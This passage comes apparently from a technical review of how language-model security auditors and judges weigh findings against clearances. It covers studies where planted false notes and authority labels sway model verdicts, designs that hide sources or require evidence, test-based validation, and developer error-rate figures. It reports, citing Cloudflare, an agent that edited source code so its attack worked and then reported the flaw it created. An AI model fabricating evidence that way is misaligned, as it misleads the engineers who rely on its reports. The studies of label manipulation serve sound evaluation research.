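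Accuracy is a poor measure of deference for a model that calls almost everything vulnerable, because an alarm can hardly push it further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

The *asymmetry* is the first shift minus the second, and is zero if models follow both kinds of note equally. It averaged +0.13 in the first four configurations. Liu and Gao then fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before running the other seven models, and found a mean of +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). On average, false assurances moved these models' verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The asymmetry was positive for all seven models except kimi-k2.6,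 which called most functions vulnerable and responded little to either kind of false note.

### Whether the models checked the notes

The models questioned alarms more often than assurances. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When prompted in a separate call to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to search for the missing check, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

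False assurances may also be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to show that something is absent. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but 36 of the vulnerable ones. The pattern varies between models. In the first experiment, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms and lost almost no accuracy, but on a later set of functions, false assurances lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78%.

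Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably help. The best one reworded each assurance as a claim still to be verified. When the assurances were false, it raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to select it, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that a note cited had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note. Leaving out all assurances lowered the detection rate by 10 points when the notes were true.

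Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The audit prompt then listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss under true notes. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points under true notes, but neither change was significant. In an earlier comparison, listing the refuted notes raised detection by 13 points, while removing them without mention raised it by 6.

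A careful reader could refute every false note from the function alone. Real errors by analysis tools may be harder to spot, in which case models would accept them more often.

### What this implies for a discard rule

A clearance is a kind of assurance, so if Liu and Gao's results carry over, a model comparing a clearance with a finding will tend to question the finding more closely. Attributing the clearance to a "senior" engineer could strengthen this tendency. MCeT's prompt already specifies which side the model should take, but the model still decides whether the two conflict, and it may find a conflict too readily if it accepts the clearance without checking what it covers.

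*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in how example verdicts in a judge's prompt affect its decisions. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the human rate. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, its acceptance rate was close to the human rate.

This remains an inference, because no published study appears to have tested it on a discard rule. A suitable test would give a model the same findings and clearances once with MCeT's labels, once with the labels swapped, and once without labels, then count the real and hallucinated findings the model drops each time. Running the test with and without the diagram would show whether the model makes better decisions when it can look for the reported fault itself.

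### Authority labels and earlier verdicts

Other experiments show that labels and earlier verdicts can change a judge's decision even when it can examine the evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could inspect the results of an AI agent's work, for example by querying a database the agent had changed. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.

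In a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but made no claim had little effect, about the same as filler text of the same length. Among notes that made a claim, those attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect and those attributed to an earlier language-model judge had the smallest.

In four of the five datasets, false reports of failure did more harm than false reports of success, the reverse of what Liu and Gao found. This may be because the notes were of a different type. The model can check an alarm about a particular line by looking at that line. It has no such place to start with a note that the agent failed to meet some of the requirements, and a strict judge can often find something to object to. Findings in a cross-checking scheme can be specific or vague, and the vague ones may get less scrutiny.

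In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked code as safe or vulnerable. On PrimeVul, the "safe" label lowered recall by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder Next and 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing "marked safe" to "passed the pre-merge security checks" reduced the effect by 63% on average in five models, so an explicit clearance may influence a model more than a report that nothing failed.

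Across all the tests on PrimeVul, recall and the false-alarm rate rose and fell together by nearly the same amount. The labels therefore made models more or less likely to report a fault, but no better at telling faulty code from sound code. Some models did the opposite of what the label suggested. GPT-5.2, for example, found fewer vulnerabilities when told the code had been marked vulnerable.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested seniority labels, although these described the code's author, not its reviewer. Recall was 13 to 24 points lower for the five open models when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer instead of a junior developer. Recall hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

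An earlier verdict can also prevent a correction. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 classify messages from marketing campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an earlier classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label, and 11% when it did. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a planted wrong label changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts to that label.

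Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score texts from 0 to 5. When the models were shown a low earlier score and a note that the text was a revision, their ratings dropped by only 0.05 points on average for code review, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

Authority labels seem to hurt a model's judgment when the labelled answers are wrong more than they help when the answers are right. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions from TruthfulQA after seeing other models' answers. When all of those answers were wrong, adding authority labels raised the models' score for endorsing falsehoods from 0.26 to 0.40. When all were right, the labels made almost no difference.

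The effect also varies by field. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing a person's credentials altered 5.8% of decisions on average across eleven models. It altered 22.6% of decisions about finance and almost none about education.

A model's explanation of its verdict may not mention a label that influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and favoured both over those labelled as a language model's, but rarely mentioned the labels in their reasons. A model's explanation for dropping a finding is therefore a poor test of whether the word "senior" caused it to do so.

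Warnings to ignore earlier verdicts have had mixed results. In the message test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy, but in a separate scoring test it did not reduce the effect. Brown and colleagues found that a one-line warning cut the share of correct verdicts that a contradicting note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that such a note corrected from 30% to 12%. At those rates, the warning reduces errors only if the judge would be right more than 58% of the time without the note.

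### Hiding the source and fixing the rule

A system can also leave the label out. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this on models that see each other's answers and then revise their own. They compared how often a model that disagreed with another adopted the other's answer and how often it kept its own. In their theory, the difference between these two rates is

((*b*(other) − *b*(own)) + (*w*(other) − *w*(own))) / *T*,

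where *b* is the strength of the model's belief in each answer before the exchange, *w* is the extra weight an answer gets because of its source, and *T* is the total belief over all answers after the exchange. If the model cannot tell which answer is its own, the two weights are equal and only the beliefs matter. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hiding the sources reduced the difference from 0.608 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-32B. This shows that the model treated both answers alike, which does not necessarily make its final answer more accurate.

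In a cross-checking scheme, knowing which check produced a statement also helps in judging how reliable the statement is. A system can leave the check's identity out of the prompt and use it only in ordinary program code. The model decides whether a finding and a clearance concern the same aspect of the same item. The program then looks up the two checks' measured error rates for that kind of fault and decides whether to drop the finding.

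*ATOBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that test systems for security flaws, divides the work in a similar way. Two model reviewers judge the same record separately, without knowing which model produced it. Another model call checks whether the passages the reviewers cite support their claims, without seeing their scores. If the reviewers agree and the passages support their claims, a fixed rule decides the result. Otherwise, a final model call decides after seeing both reviews, so the earlier verdicts may still influence it.

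Hiding how many checks reported a finding can protect findings that only one check reports. In *PRISM* (2026), which evaluates AI-written peer reviews, a verifier compares each reported flaw with the reviewed paper without being shown how many reviewers raised it. Of the flaws that experts considered valid and critical, the verifier kept 50 of 53 that a single reviewer had raised, about the same rate as for those raised by several. However, it generally tended not to reject flaws, so this result does not show that it could also remove false ones.

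The same precaution applies when people check the results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* counts a human review as an endorsement rather than an independent judgment if the reviewer could see the verdict they were checking.

The next table compares the main ways of settling a conflict between a finding and a clearance.

| Design | What the model decides | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
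| One call with ranked labels, as in MCeT | Whether the statements match and conflict, and which findings to drop | Labels can influence every decision |
| The same call without labels | The same | The model may accept the clearance without checking it, and has no information about reliability |
| Blind matching, then a fixed rule in code | Whether the statements match and conflict | False matches, and error rates that are wrong or out of date |
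| Blind matching, a separate check of the disputed item, then a fixed rule | Whether the statements match, and whether the object has the reported fault | Extra calls, and a new check that may repeat an earlier misreading |

No published study appears to have compared these designs on the same findings. A fixed rule makes such a comparison easier, because a user can store the model's matches and try different error rates or thresholds without calling the model again.

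## Requiring evidence before a finding is reported or dropped

A scheme can settle conflicts between checks by their past error rates, or it can require evidence that a person or program can inspect, such as a quoted passage, a situation in which the fault appears, or a program that triggers it. Under the second approach, the scheme does not report a finding without such evidence, however reliable the check that produced it. It can also require evidence before dropping a finding, so that another check must show why the finding is wrong.

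### Written evidence for contradictions in a document

Some faults can only be demonstrated in words. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. One of its rules is that a model transforming a user's text should change only what the user asked it to change. Another is that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back, the model will break one of these rules whatever it does.

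The researchers' tool, VeriSpec, works in three steps:

1. *Rule extraction.* A model splits the document into rules. For each one, it records when the rule applies, what behaviour it requires, its level of authority, and any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning. The August 2026 version of the Model Spec produced 405 rules.
2. *Grouping.* Comparing every pair of rules would take over 80,000 comparisons, so VeriSpec sorts them by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. All the rules in a group have the same level of authority, because the higher level already prevails when rules from different levels conflict.
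3. *Verification.* Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times and reports the contradictions it finds.

Each report must contain three things:

- a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response could satisfy both rules
- an argument that the surrounding context does not resolve the conflict

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods that used the same model and also ran five times.

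| What the model saw | Evidence required | Contradictions reported | Confirmed by reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of related rules (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 (38.5%) | $55.62 |
| The same groups | No | 221 | 3 (1.4%) | $47.46 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | $63.94 |
| The text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 (10%) | $58.64 |
| The whole document, in one call | No | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
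| The whole document, with a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |

Without the evidence requirement, most of the false reports described conflicts that the document already resolved, for example through an exception, or that a single response could avoid. The third argument is meant to catch these cases.

The gap in precision between the first two rows is far too large to be chance, even though VeriSpec's precision is based on only 13 reports and has a 95% interval of 18% to 64%. The difference between five and three confirmed contradictions could easily be chance. Recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the contradictions in the Model Spec.

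The requirement also cannot make up for poor grouping, because a model cannot give evidence of a conflict between rules that never appear together in its input. Both section-based methods had the same evidence requirement, but they found only one contradiction, between two rules in the same section.

Eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports contained all three parts and were still wrong. The same model makes the claim and writes the arguments for it, so misreading a rule can affect both. But a reader can check such a report quickly by applying the two rules to the situation described.

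The confirmed cases rest on the judgment of two reviewers chosen by the researchers, who examined each report separately and then discussed disagreements. At least one case is debatable under the paper's own definition, which requires that no response satisfy both rules. Under one rule, the model *may* be polite to avoid worsening a user's worries about their self-image, and the other rule forbids flattery. If a user who has put their child at risk asks to hear that they are not a bad mother, the model can withhold the reassurance without breaking either rule. Not counting this case as confirmed lowers VeriSpec's precision to 4 of 13, or 31%. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions, but that does not confirm each one.

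### Reviewers who try to disprove a finding

Instead of asking one model for a complete argument, a system can have separate reviewers look for reasons to reject the finding. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used this method for 31 days to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the standard that defines the programming language C++. In its final form, the procedure has four stages:

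- *Stage A:* One reviewer argues that the candidate is a real flaw, and two try to disprove it. Those two see the claim but not the reasoning behind it. The candidate survives if neither finds a refutation based on the code and the argument in its favour is plausible.
- *Stage B:* Two reviewers argue for the candidate and three against it. Of the three, one sees the full earlier analysis, one sees only the claim, and one, a stronger model, sees a selective summary.
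- *Stage C:* The system tests the candidate by running the software.
- *Stage D:* A model from a different family reviews a short summary of the candidate and the relevant places in the code.

Hiding the earlier reasoning should keep reviewers from simply following it, as judges often did when they saw an earlier verdict. The model from another family is meant to catch mistakes that related models share.

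The procedure dropped about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). On two targets that Agarwal examined after finalizing the procedure, it dropped 25 of 30 (83%). Four of the flaws that survived across the whole project received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

A high drop rate does not show that the drops were correct. Nobody independently labelled the dropped candidates, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown. Reviewers told to disprove a claim may be stricter without being better at telling real flaws from false ones. When one refutation is enough to drop a candidate, adding reviewers can also lose more real flaws. If each of five reviewers wrongly refuted 5% of the real flaws, and their errors were independent, the procedure would lose about 23% of them.

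Agarwal reconstructed most of the figures afterwards, from campaigns in which the procedure was still changing, and they do not fit together exactly. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest, which would leave about 37. Stage D removed about five more, so at most about 32 should have survived all four stages, but about 36 did. Agarwal also did not test the procedure without its individual parts, so it is unclear how much the hidden reasoning, the instruction to disprove and the different model each contributed.

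*Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that a second agent removed many false findings that the first agent missed when checking its own work. The second agent had a different prompt and a different model, and could not report findings of its own. Cloudflare considers adding the second agent far more effective than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures for the comparison.

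### Two unanimous verdicts that were wrong

In Agarwal's first campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL, all ten reviewers confirmed a flaw that did not exist. They believed that an attacker could send altered versions of an encrypted message and learn its contents from the software's responses. They wrongly assumed that whenever an altered message passed a format check, the software had recovered the real key. The software recovers a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker cannot tell whether the message passed the format check.

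Another instance of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which disproved the finding. Agarwal made the test in stage C mandatory because of this failure.

Reviewers made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a colour-management library. They unanimously rejected a possible integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the program to store. They reasoned that triggering it would take at least 174 MB of data, too much for a plausible attack. The finding survived only because a person overrode the rejection. An agent told to search other combinations of dimensions found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw later received a CVE identifier.

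### What a passed test shows

A test that triggers the reported fault is stronger evidence than further opinions, as with the trigger programs that Klieber and colleagues used. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early audits, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to use widely. Mozilla's current system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and can dismiss those it cannot reproduce. The models also improved greatly in the meantime, so testing does not explain the whole change.

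A passed test can still be misleading if the test itself is wrong. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) lists three ways in which this happened:

- An agent edited the source code so that its attack would work, then reported the flaw it had just created.
- A test demonstrated something trivial, such as that a function for executing commands executes commands.
- An attack worked but assumed an attacker who already had the access that the attack was supposed to gain.

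Agarwal describes another case, in which a test for leaked secrets in the library wolfSSL detected a value that the test itself had computed.

Cloudflare therefore runs each test on the original code and requires the agent to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. An ordinary program checks that the cited files exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding.

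Even a sound test shows only what the software does, and someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is a fault. According to Stenberg, the reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl came with programs to reproduce the problems, but most described ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an earlier report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the model had checked only by rereading the source code. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. A test would probably have reproduced those three, so comparing them with the documentation was the more useful check.

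The test also should not require proof of anything beyond the reported finding. Mozilla rates many bugs as serious because they cause certain memory errors, without requiring a working attack. Requiring one would mean dropping real flaws that are hard to exploit in the time available.

### What a failed test shows

A failed test is strong evidence against a finding only if the test would have passed had the fault been real. A test result changes the odds that a finding is real in the same way as any other check's result. The next table assumes that half of the findings are real and that a faulty test passes for 2% of the hallucinated ones.

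| Real faults that the tests trigger (*t*) | Chance the finding is real after a pass | Chance the finding is real after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 34% |
| 70% | 97% | 23% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% |

*t* strongly affects the value of a failure but hardly affects the value of a pass. If repairing a missed fault takes 20 times as long as dismissing a false finding, as in the earlier example, dropping every finding that fails its test saves time only if the tests trigger more than 95% of the real faults.

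Tests of real faults can fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system in which agents argue for and against each finding before other agents try to trigger the suspected fault. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities, some otherwise sound tests failed because MDASH had written the input in the format of the wrong testing tool. For one Windows component, Microsoft had to add a program that builds valid log files because many suspected faults could not be tested properly without it.

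Missing equipment can also prevent an agent from producing a working test. Cloudflare's agents can add tools they lack, such as a virtual machine with a particular operating system, to a request list, and they have done so 25,472 times. The company treats a finding without a working test as false. This reduces its engineers' work but must also discard some real flaws, though the company does not claim to know how many.

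The OpenSSL test was much more informative than an ordinary failure because it measured the responses that the supposed attack depended on and found no difference between them. For lcms2, the reviewers had only failed to think of a small trigger. A scheme should therefore record whether a test contradicted the finding, failed to trigger the fault or could not run. Only a contradiction is a good reason to drop a finding without further review.

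### Faults that no test can demonstrate

Requirements documents, most diagrams and the C++ standard cannot be run. In Agarwal's campaign on the standard, about 20 of 23 candidate findings held up, but 19 of these were editorial. The strongest support came from the standard's editors, who merged five corrections, and the committee, which accepted one substantive defect.

Models from one family had also confirmed a supposed defect that was actually a deliberate decision. The explanation appeared only in a list of changes between versions of a committee paper, so reading the standard alone could not have settled the question.

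Programs that implement a specification can provide indirect evidence. Agarwal compared how several C++ compilers handled 587 small programs. A difference suggests that a compiler has a bug or that the C++ standard is unclear, and someone then has to check the results against the standard. The method misses any mistake that all the compilers share.

For other documents, the evidence can be a quotation or a reference to a specific element. No passage can prove that something is missing, although a single passage can refute that claim. The best available evidence for an omission is therefore a record of the places searched and the closest match found.

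The same standard could apply to clearances, much as Liu and Gao had a separate call verify a tool's notes against the code. If MCeT's clearing check had to cite the arrow that meets each requirement, a program could compare the arrow's sender and receiver with the requirement. That comparison would have rejected the wrong clearance in the online pharmacy example, although a model could still cite the wrong element.

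### What the evidence costs

Requiring written arguments saves many hours of review for a small added expense. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, it added about $8, or 17%, to the cost of running the model. At ten minutes per report, a reviewer would need about two hours to check VeriSpec's 13 reports and about 37 hours to check the 221 reports from the direct question.

| Form of evidence | Published cost | Main weakness |
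|---|---|---|
| Written arguments (Xie and colleagues) | About $56 for a document with 405 rules | The arguments can repeat the original misreading |
| Attempts at refutation, followed by tests (Agarwal) | About $250 in subscription fees for the project, without the researcher's own time | Reviewers can reject real faults or share a mistake |
| Tests on running software (Cloudflare) | Three to four hours for about 30,000 lines of code, and just over 14 hours in the slowest run | Needs a working test environment, and some real faults are hard to trigger |

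The three projects looked for different faults, and their costs include the search for candidates, so the table does not show which form of evidence is cheapest for the same task. A scheme can combine the forms by requiring a written argument for every finding and running tests only on the findings that survive.

### Error rates reported by developers

Several companies published results in 2026 for review systems that verify findings before showing them to users. The figures are the developers' own and measure different things.

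Microsoft ran MDASH on a private device driver with 21 planted flaws. It found all 21 and reported no false positives in that run. It also found 96% of 28 known flaws in an older version of one Windows component. Both tests measure recall on flaws that people had planted or already discovered, which may be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

At Cloudflare, about 12,057 of 20,799 candidate findings (58%) survived validation. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Removing duplicates and misattributed or low-risk findings left 7,245 for engineers. These figures show only how many findings survived each step, and Cloudflare did not publish the share of the 7,245 that engineers found to be correct.

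Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that reviews proposed code changes for an average of $15 to $25 each. The company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because engineers may have ignored some false findings without marking them. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false-positive rates fell by more than half during testing, but gives no starting rate. The drop could have been from 80% to 39%, or from 10% to 4%.

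Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, from a search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% of the assessed findings to be valid and confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4%. If the assessed findings were easier to reproduce than the rest, the rates for the full set would be lower.

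In these statistics, Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if maintainers may decline to fix it because the affected code is rarely reachable or the attack falls outside what the project tries to prevent.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questions a later figure of 91.4%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. At the time, Anthropic's public list showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. Another 2,096 were with maintainers and not yet confirmed as fixed, so these counts do not give an error rate either. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Reproducing a flaw confirms that it exists, but its severity also depends on how people use the software.
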